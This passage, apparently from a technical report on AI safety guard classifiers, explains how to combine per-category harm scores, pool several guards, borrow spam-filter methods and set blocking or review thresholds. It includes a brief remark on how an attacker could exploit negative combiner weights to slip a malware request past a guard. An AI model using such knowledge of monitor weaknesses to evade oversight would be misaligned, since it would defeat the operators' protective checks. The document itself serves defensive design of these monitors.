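| Three of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| One of 0.3, thirteen of 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fourteen of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The average is unsuitable for separate categories because thirteen irrelevant scores dilute the one that matters. The other three rules agree when one score is much larger than the rest. They differ when several scores are similar, which happens when categories overlap or when all the scores are near their lowest usual value.

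The maximum is a common choice. Iris's default rule is equivalent to it, and ShieldGemma's developers combine their model's separate answers by taking the highest probability over all harms. They evaluated the result by the area under the precision-recall curve and by F1 at the best threshold. Neither measure depends on calibration, so ShieldGemma's good results are evidence only that the maximum ranks messages well.

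If the category probabilities are accurate, their maximum can be lower than the any-violation probability but never higher. A message with three scores of 0.3 gets the same result as a message with one, because the rule ignores evidence that accumulates across categories. Noise in the scores can also make the maximum too high, because the highest of 14 scores is often the one with the largest upward error. Suppose the correct probability is 0.0001 in every category and each logit has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The largest of 14 such errors averages about 3.4, which multiplies the odds by about 30. The maximum is then around 0.003, although the any-violation probability can't exceed 0.0014.

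The independence formula is more sensitive to small scores. Few models give harmless messages a score of exactly zero, and 14 scores of 0.01 combine to 0.13. That could be right if the scores were accurate, but traffic in which every category has a prevalence of 1% would be very unusual. More often, 0.01 is just the lowest score the model tends to produce. Temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 makes the problem worse because it raises low scores. At T = 2, the combined result for 14 scores of 0.001 rises from 0.014 to about 0.35. Anyone using this formula should first correct the category scores for prevalence, then check that the combined scores for a random sample of traffic average to the known prevalence.

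Overlapping categories also make the formula count the same offence more than once. When ShieldGemma's developers tested GPT-4, it classified 76% of hate speech items as harassment too. If a single insult gives a message a score of 0.5 in both categories, the formula raises the combined score to 0.75 without any new evidence.

### False positives under an OR rule

An OR rule flags a message if any category score reaches that category's threshold. If all categories share the same threshold, this is equivalent to applying that threshold to the maximum score.

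The bounds apply to false positives as well. Suppose each of 14 categories wrongly flags 0.5% of benign messages. The whole system's false-positive rate is 0.5% if they all flag the same messages and 7% if they all flag different ones. If the errors are independent, it is 6.8%, close to the worst case. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, precision is about 15% when the system's false-positive rate is 0.5% and 1.3% when it is 7%. The individual rates are the same in both cases, so a report that lists only those rates doesn't show the combined rate, which determines the reviewers' workload.

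The operator can measure this number by running the guard on benign messages from live traffic and counting how many reach at least one threshold. To keep the total below 0.5% however the errors overlap, each of the 14 categories may wrongly flag at most 0.5% ÷ 14, or about 0.036%, of benign messages. This limit lowers recall, and it is stricter than necessary when the categories tend to flag the same messages.

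Every category added to an OR rule can produce new false positives, even if the traffic contains no real violations of that category. An operator who doesn't need a separate copyright category, for example, would do better to leave it out of the verdict, even though the guard provides it.

### Why calibrated categories can give a miscalibrated result

Even perfectly calibrated category scores may give a poor combined score. In the example below, 200 messages have a fraud score of 0.5 but differ in their score for illegal activities.

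| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 100 |
| Fraud score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Illegal-activities score | 0.9 | 0 |
| Messages that are fraud | 90 | 10 |
| Messages that are illegal activities | 90 (the same ones) | 0 |
| Maximum of the two scores | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Actual share of violations | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The fraud score is calibrated, because 100 of the 200 messages are fraud. The illegal-activities score is calibrated too. But the maximum and the independence formula both give 0.5 for Group 2, which is five times the actual risk, because real fraud in this example nearly always raises both scores, and a high fraud score on its own is usually a false alarm.

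This is consistent with the lower bound, which holds for probabilities based on the same information. Given both scores, the probability of fraud in Group 2 is 0.1. Calibrating the fraud score alone makes it right only on average over the two groups.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) states that combining calibrated scores does not generally preserve calibration, whether they are combined by a maximum, an average or a learned combiner. Combined scores therefore need their own calibration. The operator takes a labelled sample of live traffic, compares the combined score with the share of messages that violate at least one category, and fits a correction such as Platt scaling. This needs fewer labels than calibrating every category, because a violation of any kind counts as a positive example. For example, an audit that finds 300 violations may include only three from the rarest category.

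The correction is right only for the mix of categories in the sample. If a combined score of 0.5 means a 10% risk when it comes from fraud and a 60% risk when it comes from self-harm, the fitted value lies between the two and changes when fraud becomes more common. Rescaling the maximum can't distinguish the two cases, because they have the same maximum. A method that distinguishes them has to use more information than the highest score.

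### Which errors count

Research on multi-label classification helps explain why separate category outputs are a weak basis for one verdict. Dembczyński and colleagues compare Hamming loss, which is the share of labels that are wrong, with subset 0/1 loss, which counts a prediction as wrong unless every label is right. A classifier can minimise Hamming loss by predicting each label whose probability is above 0.5, so it needs only the probability of each label. To minimise subset 0/1 loss, it has to find the most probable combination of labels, which requires some knowledge of how the labels depend on one another.

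The two methods give the same prediction if the labels are conditionally independent or if one combination of labels has a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise, they can differ greatly. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the best predictions for Hamming loss can raise the expected subset loss by up to 0.5 above its minimum. The best predictions for subset loss can raise the expected Hamming loss above its minimum by an amount approaching (m − 2)/(m + 2) for m labels, which is 0.75 for 14 categories. They conclude that researchers should not expect one classifier to do well on both losses.

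Neither loss matches the decision to allow or flag a message, which depends only on whether the message violates any category. Suppose a message has a 0.1 probability of violating each of eight categories, can violate at most one of them, and has a 0.2 probability of violating none. Each category's probability is below 0.5, so the best prediction for Hamming loss is no violation. No violation is also the most probable combination of labels, at 0.2. But the probability that the message violates some category is 0.8.

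To make this decision well, an operator needs the probability that no label applies. This single number is far easier to estimate than the probabilities of all 16,384 label combinations, and a guard can learn it directly.

### A separate safe-or-unsafe output

Some guards have separate outputs for the overall verdict and the categories. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard of 0.3 billion parameters that predicts in one pass whether a prompt is safe, which of 14 harm categories it falls into, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies (ways of getting around a model's safety rules) it uses. The harm and jailbreak outputs each include a "benign" label. If either output gives any other label, an override rule can change the verdict from safe to unsafe, but never from unsafe to safe.

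Zaratiana and colleagues measured what these overrides contribute. The table shows F1 for prompts on five benchmarks:

| Verdict based on | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety output only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety or jailbreak | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
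| Safety, harm or jailbreak | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

They adopted the harm override because it had the best average, but that choice depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. SimpleSafetyTests has no safe prompts that an override could wrongly flag, and HarmBench consists largely of clearly harmful prompts. On the other three benchmarks, the safety output alone averages 82.0, compared with 80.6 with the harm override, 80.7 with the jailbreak override and 79.6 with both. These results favour using the safety output alone for live traffic, where nearly every message is benign.

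For responses, the harm override left average F1 unchanged at 82.7. It raised F1 on HarmBench from 88.9 to 91.0 and lowered it slightly on the other three benchmarks, including XSTest, which contains harmless items that resemble harmful ones. A different override, which applies only to responses, changes the verdict to safe if the guard detects a refusal. It can reduce recall because a harmful response that the guard mistakes for a refusal will be marked safe.

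Single words triggered many of the false positives. GLiGuard classified "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and a question about family gatherings as hate. But some of the flags counted as errors were arguably correct, such as the one for "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which one benchmark labels as safe.

Two design choices probably make the harm override hurt performance more. First, if no label reaches 0.5, the guard outputs the most probable label, so a harm category at 0.3 can override a safe verdict when "benign" scores lower. Second, GPT-4.1 assigned harm categories only to items that people had already marked as unsafe, and all safe items were automatically labeled "benign". The harm output therefore learned nearly the same distinction as the safety output, so joining the two with OR amounts to estimating the same verdict twice and choosing "unsafe" whenever the estimates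 disagree.

A separate overall output can show that a message is almost certainly harmful even when its category is unclear, which category scores can't do. But the two kinds of output may contradict each other. If the overall score is 0.02 and the fraud score is 0.6, at least one must be wrong, because the probability of any violation can't be lower than the probability of fraud. An operator can log such cases and have some of them reviewed. An operator can also avoid most of the false positives of an OR rule by using the overall output to decide whether to flag a message and the category scores to decide what happens next.

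### Learned combiners and classifier chains

If a guard has no overall score, an operator can train a small model to produce one from the category scores. Logistic regression, the usual choice, multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a sigmoid to the total. The training labels record whether each message contained any violation. The model can learn to give less weight to categories that often give false alarms or whose scores mostly duplicate those of other categories.

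*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) shows how much such weights can matter. Language models answered several simpler questions about each item, and the answers were combined into one score. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, plain averaging gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.462, near chance, while logistic regression reached 0.912. Some of the questions pointed in opposite directions, so their answers cancelled out in the average. The regression corrected for this by giving two of the questions large negative weights. Reversing the answers to those two by hand before averaging recovered only part of the loss.

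A higher score in any category is evidence of harm, so negative weights are hard to justify. If sexual content had a negative weight, an attacker could lower the overall score of a malware request by adding sexual content to it. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, requires every weight to be zero or positive, so a rise in any of its three signals cannot lower the final score.

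A weighted sum of logits can miss a violation because the logits of categories the content doesn't violate can vary widely for no useful reason. If 13 of them fall from −4.6 to −6.9, their scores change only from 0.01 to 0.001, but with weights of 1 the sum drops by 30, enough to cancel the high logit of a violated category. Combining scores between 0 and 1 instead, as CRC-Screen does, avoids this.

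Rare categories are the main weakness of a learned combiner. If self-harm makes up 1% of the violations in the training data, ignoring the self-harm score raises the combiner's training loss very little. An operator could keep a separate threshold for each serious category alongside the combined score, and accept the extra false positives.

Combiners can also use explicit knowledge about how categories relate. *R²-Guard* (2024) feeds the scores of several existing guards into a probabilistic model with logical rules linking the categories. It outperformed an ensemble that took the maximum of the same guards' scores, with little extra running time. Both methods used the same scores, so the gain must have come from how R²-Guard combined them.

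A classifier chain, the method analysed in *Bayes-Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains*, predicts the categories one after another and uses the earlier labels as additional inputs. For the any-violation probability, a guard needs to follow only one path through the chain, the one on which every earlier category is absent:

P(any violation) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_m)

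Here q_i is the probability of category i for this message, given that none of the earlier categories apply. The formula looks like the one for independence, but it is exact even when the categories depend on each other. For three categories with probabilities of 0.3 that never occur together, the values of q are 0.3, 0.43 and 0.75, and the result is 0.9. If the three always occur together, the values of q are 0.3, 0 and 0, and the result is 0.3. In practice, each q is an estimate, so small upward errors in 14 of them add up as they do in the independence formula. A chain is worth considering if the operator also needs probabilities for combinations of categories. Otherwise, a single safe-or-unsafe output is simpler.

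### Routing to specialised guards

Running only the relevant detectors also limits the accumulation of false positives. In RouteGuard, the system that Mo and colleagues tested on GuardZoo, a router first identifies the areas of risk that a conversation may involve, then passes the conversation to specialised guards for those areas. The five guards cover AI agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The final result is the union of the categories reported by the selected guards. If the router identifies no area, the system treats the conversation as safe.

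The advantage over an OR across all five guards is that the other guards can raise a false alarm only on messages the router sends them. If the router sends on only 2% of benign messages, the false-positive rate of the whole system can't exceed 2%. But the system also misses any violation that the router doesn't send on.

The baselines in the comparison below are single guards that Mo and colleagues trained on the same data. Category F1 is the F1 score over the pooled decisions for all categories. The new sources are two datasets that Mo and colleagues kept out of training.

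| | Unsafe F1, familiar sources | Category F1, familiar sources | Unsafe F1, new sources | Category F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 71.8 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 70.4 | 66.1 | 46.4 |

RouteGuard's routing made almost no difference on familiar sources. On new sources, it clearly improved the choice of category, but its safe-or-unsafe verdicts scored only 0.2 points higher than Llama Guard 3's. Specialisation helped most with agents' actions, where a specialist guard with 0.6 billion parameters scored 94.4 and a general guard of the same size scored 80.6. The small specialist was slightly worse than the general guard on non-violent misconduct. RouteGuard outputs lists of categories rather than scores, so an operator who wanted the probability of any violation would have to derive it from the token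 probabilities of the router and the guards.

### Pooling estimates of the same violation

Now suppose that two guards both score a message for fraud. If their evidence is independent, both among fraud messages and among other messages, Bayes' rule gives

combined odds = odds from guard 1 × odds from guard 2 / prior odds

With two scores of 0.3 and a prevalence of 0.1%, the combined probability is 0.995. It is much higher than either score because each guard alone raises the probability from 0.1% to 30%, which is strong evidence. If the guards learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, however, the second score adds no evidence and the combined probability stays at 0.3.

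Spam filters faced this problem with words instead of guards. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, estimated for each word the probability that an email containing it is spam. The filter took the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined them as follows:

spam score = product of all p / (product of all p + product of all (1 − p))

Two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 give a combined probability of 0.9997. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam and reported that the exact threshold hardly mattered because few emails scored in the middle.

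Peters (2002) showed, in a message to a Python developers' mailing list, that this formula follows from Bayes' rule only if half of all email is spam, because it leaves out the prior odds. For the two fraud scores of 0.3, Graham's formula gives 0.16 instead of 0.995, because it treats any score below 0.5 as evidence of innocence. Peters suggested training on email with the real proportion of spam and including that proportion in the formula.

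Multiplying also assumes that the words are independent. According to the *Background Reading* page for SpamBayes, a filter that began with Graham's formula, emails with HTML formatting contained many clues that always appeared together, such as "font" and "table". The filter counted each clue as separate evidence, which unfairly penalised legitimate HTML email. Scores clustered near 0 and 1, including many of the wrong ones.

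### Robinson's rule and the "unsure" zone

Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed a rule that measures the evidence for each side separately. It uses a method by the statistician R. A. Fisher for combining several probabilities into one test. For n words:

1. Calculate −2 times the sum of ln(1 − p) over all words. Very spammy words make this number large.
2. Find the probability that a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom would exceed this number. Subtract it from 1 to get S, which is near 1 if there is strong evidence of spam.
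3. Do the same with ln(p) in place of ln(1 − p) to get H, which is near 1 if there is strong evidence of legitimate email.
4. The final score is (1 + S − H)/2.

If an email has eight words at 0.99 and seven at 0.01, Graham's formula gives it a score of 0.99, because seven words from each side cancel and one 0.99 word remains. Robinson's formula gives it 0.50, because S and H are both close to 1. Robinson's score is also near 0.50 when there is little evidence either way. A typical email with conflicting evidence is spam forwarded to a friend for discussion. *How low can you go?* (Peters, 2003) observes that Bayesian combining tends to be absurdly confident about such emails, whether it is right or wrong.

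SpamBayes gave messages with scores in the middle of the scale a third verdict, "unsure". Meyer's *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* gives the default range as 0.20 to 0.90, which is lopsided because losing a legitimate email is worse than seeing a spam. Typically, 1% to 5% of messages fell into this range. In one test from the mailing-list post *spamprob combining*, fewer than 0.08% of messages scored in the middle, but these included over 64% of the errors. With Graham's formula, all the errors in that test scored almost exactly 0 or 1, so no middle range could have caught them.

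Sending messages with conflicting evidence to a person suits guard classifiers, but the spam-filter cutoffs do not transfer. Robinson says the final score is not a true probability, and the word probabilities are deliberately calculated without accounting for how common spam is. Meyer also found that the ratio of spam to legitimate email in the unsure range depended heavily on the ratio in the whole mail stream. If violations make up 0.1% of traffic, an unsure range set on balanced data would probably contain almost only benign messages.

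Neither spam rule works for combining scores from different categories. Suppose a message scores 0.9 for self-harm and 0.01 in each of 13 other categories. Graham's and Robinson's formulas both give practically zero, because they treat the 13 low scores as evidence that the message is harmless. This makes sense for words, which are all evidence about whether a message is spam, but a message about suicide is just as serious when it contains no fraud.

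The opposite mistake is to use the independence formula for several estimates of one violation. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) does this for channels such as an email's links and its text, after calibrating each channel's score. It aims to let one confident channel raise the alarm, where a weighted average would dilute that channel's score. But a channel with strong evidence of innocence can never lower the combined score. The formula also counts the base rate once per channel, so three channels with no evidence, each at a base rate of 0.1%, combine to 0.3%.

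### Averaging and learned weights

In practice, the evidence from several guards is neither independent nor identical, so the data have to show how much each one adds. Lynam and Cormack (2006), in *On-line Spam Filter Fusion*, tested this on 53 spam filters and 318,482 emails. The table shows how much spam each method missed when it could wrongly block only 0.1% of legitimate email:

| Method | Spam missed |
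|---|---|
| Best single filter | 3.78% |
| Average of log-odds | 1.78% |
| Share of filters voting "spam" | 1.66% |
| Support vector machine | 1.29% |
| Logistic regression | 1.20% |

Lynam and Cormack calculated each filter's log-odds as the logarithm of a ratio: the number of earlier spam emails that scored no higher than the new email, divided by the number of earlier legitimate emails that scored no lower. The filters' own scores therefore did not need to be calibrated. Averaging the log-odds, rather than adding them as in Bayes' rule, prevents 53 similar filters from producing far too much confidence. Like *CRC-Screen*, they allowed no negative weights in the logistic regression, because they regarded such weights as a sign of overfitting.

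Combining even a small group of filters helped. On one collection, four filters chosen and weighted using different data missed 1.07% of spam, compared with 1.78% for the best single filter. The learned methods had a clear advantage only on very large collections. On the smallest collection, which had about 7,000 emails, simple voting ranked emails best.

Combining guards will probably bring smaller gains than combining the spam filters did. Seventeen organisations had developed the filters independently, whereas many guards are trained on the same public datasets. Positive examples were also plentiful in the spam experiment, because about 36% of the emails were spam and the correct label was revealed after every message. With few labelled violations, a vote or an average of log-odds is a safer starting point than learned weights. The same applies to mixed systems, such as one that averages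 a guard's score with the score from a probe of the assistant's internal state.

Calibrating each guard before pooling does not always help. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, tested six ways of pooling the judges' ratings, with and without calibrating the ratings first. Calibration improved all six on one dataset of reviews, but on another it improved two and made four worse, including the plain average. An operator should therefore compare pooling with and without prior calibration on labelled messages, and calibrate the pooled score whichever is chosen.

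## Choosing thresholds and actions

Even with accurate probabilities, an operator still has to choose the probability at which the system blocks a message or sends it to a reviewer. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost rule

Let p be the live probability that a message is a violation. Let c_FP be the cost of blocking a benign message and c_FN the cost of allowing a violation, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Allowing the message has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Blocking is at least as cheap when

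(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and solving for p gives the rule:

block when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If allowing a violation is 19 times as harmful as blocking a benign message, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The system will then block some messages that are 95% likely to be benign. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. The loss from a fraud depends on the amount, so each payment has its own threshold. Similarly, a request for malware may need a lower threshold if the assistant can run code as well as write it.

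The threshold depends only on how harmful a missed violation is relative to a wrong block, so an operator can also work out this ratio from an existing threshold. A threshold t implies that a missed violation is (1 − t)/t times as harmful as a wrong block. At the usual default of 0.5, the two are equally harmful, and at 0.99, a wrong block is 99 times as harmful as a miss. An operator who is reluctant to quantify harm can at least check whether the current threshold implies a defensible ratio.

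### Review as a third action

Suppose each review carries a loss of r, for staff time and delay, and reviewers always reach the right verdict. In the table, the loss is 10 for a wrong block and 100 for a missed violation, and r = 1.

| Action | Expected cost | Cost when p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | p × c_FN | 5 |
| Review | r | 1 |
| Block | (1 − p) × c_FP | 9.5 |

Review has the lowest expected cost when p lies between r/c_FN and 1 − r/c_FP, which is between 1% and 90% here. Without reviewers, the operator would block everything above 9%. Reviewers therefore take some messages the system would otherwise have allowed and many it would have blocked. At these error costs, review would never be worthwhile if it cost more than about 9.

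Reviewers also make mistakes, and this affects the upper limit most. If they miss one violation in ten, the expected cost of a review rises by p × 0.1 × 100. The lower limit rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but the upper limit falls from 90% to 45%. Above 45%, the cost of the review plus the risk of a missed violation is greater than the risk of a wrong block.

### Weighing different harms

When categories differ in severity, the probability of a violation is a poor guide to what needs attention. In the following example, the loss from a wrong block is again 10.

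| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible violation | biological weapons | mild harassment |
| Probability | 2% | 60% |
| Harm if allowed | 10,000 | 5 |
| Expected cost of allowing | 200 | 3 |
| Expected cost of blocking | 9.8 | 4 |
| Better automatic action | block | allow |

The thresholds are 0.1% for biological weapons and 67% for mild harassment. A reviewer with time for only one of these messages should review A, because at a review cost of 1, reviewing A saves 8.8 compared with blocking it, while reviewing B saves only 2 compared with allowing it. A queue sorted by the probability of any violation would put B first.

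With several categories, the expected harm of allowing a message is the sum of each category's probability times its harm. This sum can justify action even if no category reaches its own threshold. For example, if a message has a 0.08% chance of being about biological weapons and a separate 0.08% chance of being about chemical weapons, and both harms are 10,000, allowing it has an expected harm of 16. Blocking it has an expected harm of just under 10. If two categories are different names for the same offence, however, the operator should count the harm only once.

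### What the rule requires of calibration

The rule compares a probability with a fixed threshold, so the score has to be accurate near that threshold. Errors elsewhere change the action only if they move a message across it. If a guard gives 0.98 to messages that are violations 70% of the time, a 5% threshold will still lead to the right action.

The probability must also be calibrated for live traffic. Suppose an operator applies a 5% threshold to scores calibrated on an equal mix of violations and benign traffic, but only 0.1% of live traffic is violating. The threshold then treats a missed violation as about 19,000 times as harmful as a wrong block, instead of 19 times.

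A guard's scores don't need full calibration if they rank messages well. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers tend to give extreme probabilities but rank items correctly, and recommends finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. For a 5% threshold, the operator labels messages in narrow score bands and looks for the band where one in twenty is a violation. For grave categories with a threshold of 0.1%, this takes too many labels, because finding 100 violations in such a band would require about 100,000 labels. Thresholds this low depend largely on judgment and on the prevalence correction. Hu found an average calibration error of 0.13 for dedicated guards, which is larger than many thresholds that the cost rule produces.

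*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compares three ways to turn a risk budget into a threshold. The budget is the largest acceptable share of violations among the items that the system lets through. The naive method uses the budget as the threshold, which is safe only if the scores are exactly calibrated. The empirical method picks the threshold with the fewest false positives among those that met the budget on labelled data. The third method adds a statistical test and returns no threshold if none passes. The budgets in the study range from 5% to 50%, which would be too loose to be useful when violations are rare. If 0.1% of items are violations, a system that allows everything meets all of these budgets.

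### Other targets, and what happens when prevalence changes

Operators often choose a threshold to meet some target other than cost. The table below shows what five such targets would mean for the guard from the first example, which catches 90% of violations when it wrongly flags 1% of benign messages. The figures hold if the logits of violations and of benign messages follow two bell curves of equal width and the scores are calibrated for a balanced mix. The cutoffs apply to these uncorrected scores.

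| Target | Cutoff at 1% prevalence | Recall | Cutoff at 0.1% prevalence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule: act at a live probability of 5% | 0.839 | 91% | 0.981 | 76% |
| Wrongly flag at most 1% of benign messages | 0.868 | 90% | 0.868 | 90% |
| Precision of at least 50% | 0.883 | 89% | 0.994 | 65% |
| Review capacity: flag 1% of traffic | 0.977 | 78% | 0.882 | 89% |
| Highest F1 | 0.985 | 74% | 0.998 | 55% |

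A cutoff chosen to meet a false-positive limit or a minimum recall still works when prevalence changes, because the false-positive rate depends only on benign messages and recall depends only on violations. But neither target controls precision, which is 48% at the higher prevalence and 8% at the lower one.

The cost rule still holds as long as the operator applies it to corrected probabilities. The 5% threshold on those probabilities stays the same, but the equivalent cutoff on the uncorrected score moves when the operator updates the prevalence correction.

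A cutoff chosen to meet **a precision floor** no longer meets it when prevalence falls. The cutoff that gives 50% precision at the higher prevalence gives only 9% at the lower one. A precision floor can also be misleading because precision is an average over all flagged messages. At a prevalence of 0.1%, messages exactly at the cutoff for 50% precision have only a 14% chance of being violations, but near-certain violations with higher scores raise the average.

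**A capacity threshold** moves in the opposite direction from a cost-based one when violations become more common. If they become ten times as common, they take up more of the queue, so the cutoff rises and recall falls from 89% to 78%. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts thresholds that match capacity with "prediction-based" ones, such as a minimum recall, which stay the same however many staff are available. Operators can usefully calculate both a capacity threshold and a cost-based one. If the capacity threshold is higher, the messages that score between the two are worth reviewing but nobody has time for them, which is an argument for hiring more reviewers.

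A false-positive limit that holds when prevalence changes can still fail on a different dataset. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for seven models so that each would wrongly flag at most 5% of safe items in the training data. On another safety benchmark, the false-positive rates ranged from 2.6% to 27.0% when each model's score was averaged over several prompts, and from 0.4% to 52.1% when it came from a single chosen prompt.

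### Thresholds that maximise F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1. To see why, write F1 in terms of true positives (tp), false positives (fp) and false negatives (fn):

F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

The denominator of F1 equals the number of flagged messages plus the number of violations. Flagging one more message, with a violation probability of s, therefore adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2s to the numerator. This raises F1 if 2s is greater than the current F1, or equivalently if s is above F1/2.

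The best threshold for F1 can therefore never exceed 0.5, and it depends on how well the classifier does on the whole batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a message with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, maximising F1 means flagging the message. If all the other messages in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the message passes. Under the cost rule, the right action would be the same in both batches because the message's risk is the same.

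The result also explains why thresholds tuned on balanced benchmarks work poorly when violations are rare. The guard in the table above reaches an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced test, at a threshold of 0.48. At a live prevalence of 0.1%, that score corresponds to a violation probability of about 0.09%. Keeping that threshold, the guard would wrongly flag 3.7% of benign messages and its F1 would fall to 0.05. A new threshold could raise its F1 to 0.61.

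*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the F1 of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, not the usual 0.5. If the scores were calibrated, a peak at 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2, so both models' scores were probably too low for that benchmark. This fits Hu's finding that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma 50.2%. But the low threshold suits the benchmark's mix of safe and unsafe items, and using it on live traffic could produce many false positives.

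Some guards let operators choose how strict to be. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives one risk score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose enforcement. Operators with a small labelled set can instead choose the threshold that maximises F1 on it. The set needs to have a realistic violation rate, or its benign items need to be weighted to match one.

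F1 is also a problem when a guard can't recognise a category at all. If every message has the same score, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1, however rare the violations are. Lipton and colleagues saw this in a system that labelled medical articles from a set of 26,853 subject terms. With thresholds tuned to maximise macro F1, the system assigned several very rare terms to more than a third of the test documents. The threshold for "Platypus" was 0.000234. The best F1 for that term was only 0.00047, but this hardly affected an average over thousands of terms. Micro F1, which pools the decisions for all labels before calculating F1, has the opposite effect, because it barely falls when the classifier ignores a rare label it can't recognise.

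### Separate thresholds for each category

*PGuard* (2026) shows how far apart category thresholds can be. PGuard, from Alibaba, is a small add-on that reads the internal states of the assistant model while it processes a request and writes a response. It scores 29 categories and flags a position in the text if any category's probability reaches its threshold. The developers tuned the thresholds on held-out validation data, separately for requests and responses and for text and images. The published values range from 10% to 99%. These are some of the text thresholds for two versions of PGuard that run on the same assistant model, Qwen3-8B:

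| Category | Version with a recurrent network: requests | Responses | Version with moving averages: requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug crimes | 83% | 97% | 25% | 38% |
| Mental health | 47% | 99% | 35% | 41% |
| Defamation | 24% | 23% | 10% | 34% |
| Minors committing crimes | 18% | 19% | 10% | 10% |

The harm of an answer about drugs does not depend on which version of the guard scored it, so a difference between 97% and 38% must come from the scores. Separate thresholds can reflect different harms and can also correct for miscalibration, and PGuard's seem to do mostly the latter. A system is easier to maintain if each score is calibrated first and thresholds are then set according to harm, because the operator has to redo only the calibration after an update to the guard.

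No published threshold is below 10%, and many of the image thresholds are exactly 10%, which suggests that the threshold search stopped there. For a grave category, the cost rule can require a much lower threshold on a calibrated live probability. But the text thresholds are too loose for automatic blocking when violations are rare. PGuard's versions flagged, on average, 3.7% to 5.1% of benign text requests. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would be below 3% even if the guard caught every violation.

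### Optimising thresholds inside a policy

Categories also interact through the operator's policy. Son, Lew and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, studied moderation services that sell scores for narrow questions, such as whether an image shows a weapon. Each customer combines the answers with its own Boolean rule. A platform for children might remove an item if it shows

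children AND (a weapon OR physical violence)

In a rule like this, the best threshold for weapons depends on the other two. Their method, TruSThresh, searches for all the thresholds together, aiming for the highest recall at a required precision:

1. Replace each score with its rank among all scores for that question, divided by the number of items. The results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 even if the original scores were bunched together.
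2. Apply the current thresholds to get a 0 or 1 for each question, then work out the rule with arithmetic. "A AND B" becomes A × B, "A OR B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), and "NOT A" becomes 1 − A.
3. Calculate the loss, which is −recall plus a penalty if precision is below the target.
4. Estimate how a small change in each threshold would affect the loss. A yes-or-no decision gives no such information, because it usually stays the same when the threshold moves slightly. The method therefore replaces the step with a smooth curve for items near the threshold and ignores all others. It also learns how wide this region should be.
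5. Adjust the thresholds and repeat, then convert the final ranks back into scores.

The search takes a few seconds and leaves the model unchanged. Son and colleagues tested it on UnSmile, a Korean hate speech dataset with nine categories, in two tasks. In the filtering task, the system removes reported content if any category applies. In the skipping task, it exempts new content from review if no category applies, so recall is the share of harmless items that skip review. The table compares the recall of TruSThresh and SGLThresh, an earlier method of the same type, at two levels of required precision, with the best penalty weight for each method.

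| Method | Filtering, 90% precision | Filtering, 97.5% | Skipping, 90% precision | Skipping, 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for every category | 90.7% | missed target | missed target | missed target |
| One category at a time | 67.3% | 32.2% | missed target | missed target |
| SGLThresh | 94.3% | 71.5% | 22.5% | 4.8% |
| TruSThresh | 94.4% | 74.5% | 30.8% | 14.4% |
| Model trained for the specific policy | 90.7% | 78.6% | 27.6% | 2.4% |

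The ranking step matters most. Son and colleagues found that adding only this step to SGLThresh raised its recall in the skipping task from 2.5% to 14.8% at a required precision of 95%. They also tested TruSThresh on 23,596 items from the social app Azar, with ten questions and a policy written by experts. At 98.5% precision, its recall was 6.5% higher, in relative terms, than with the experts' own thresholds.

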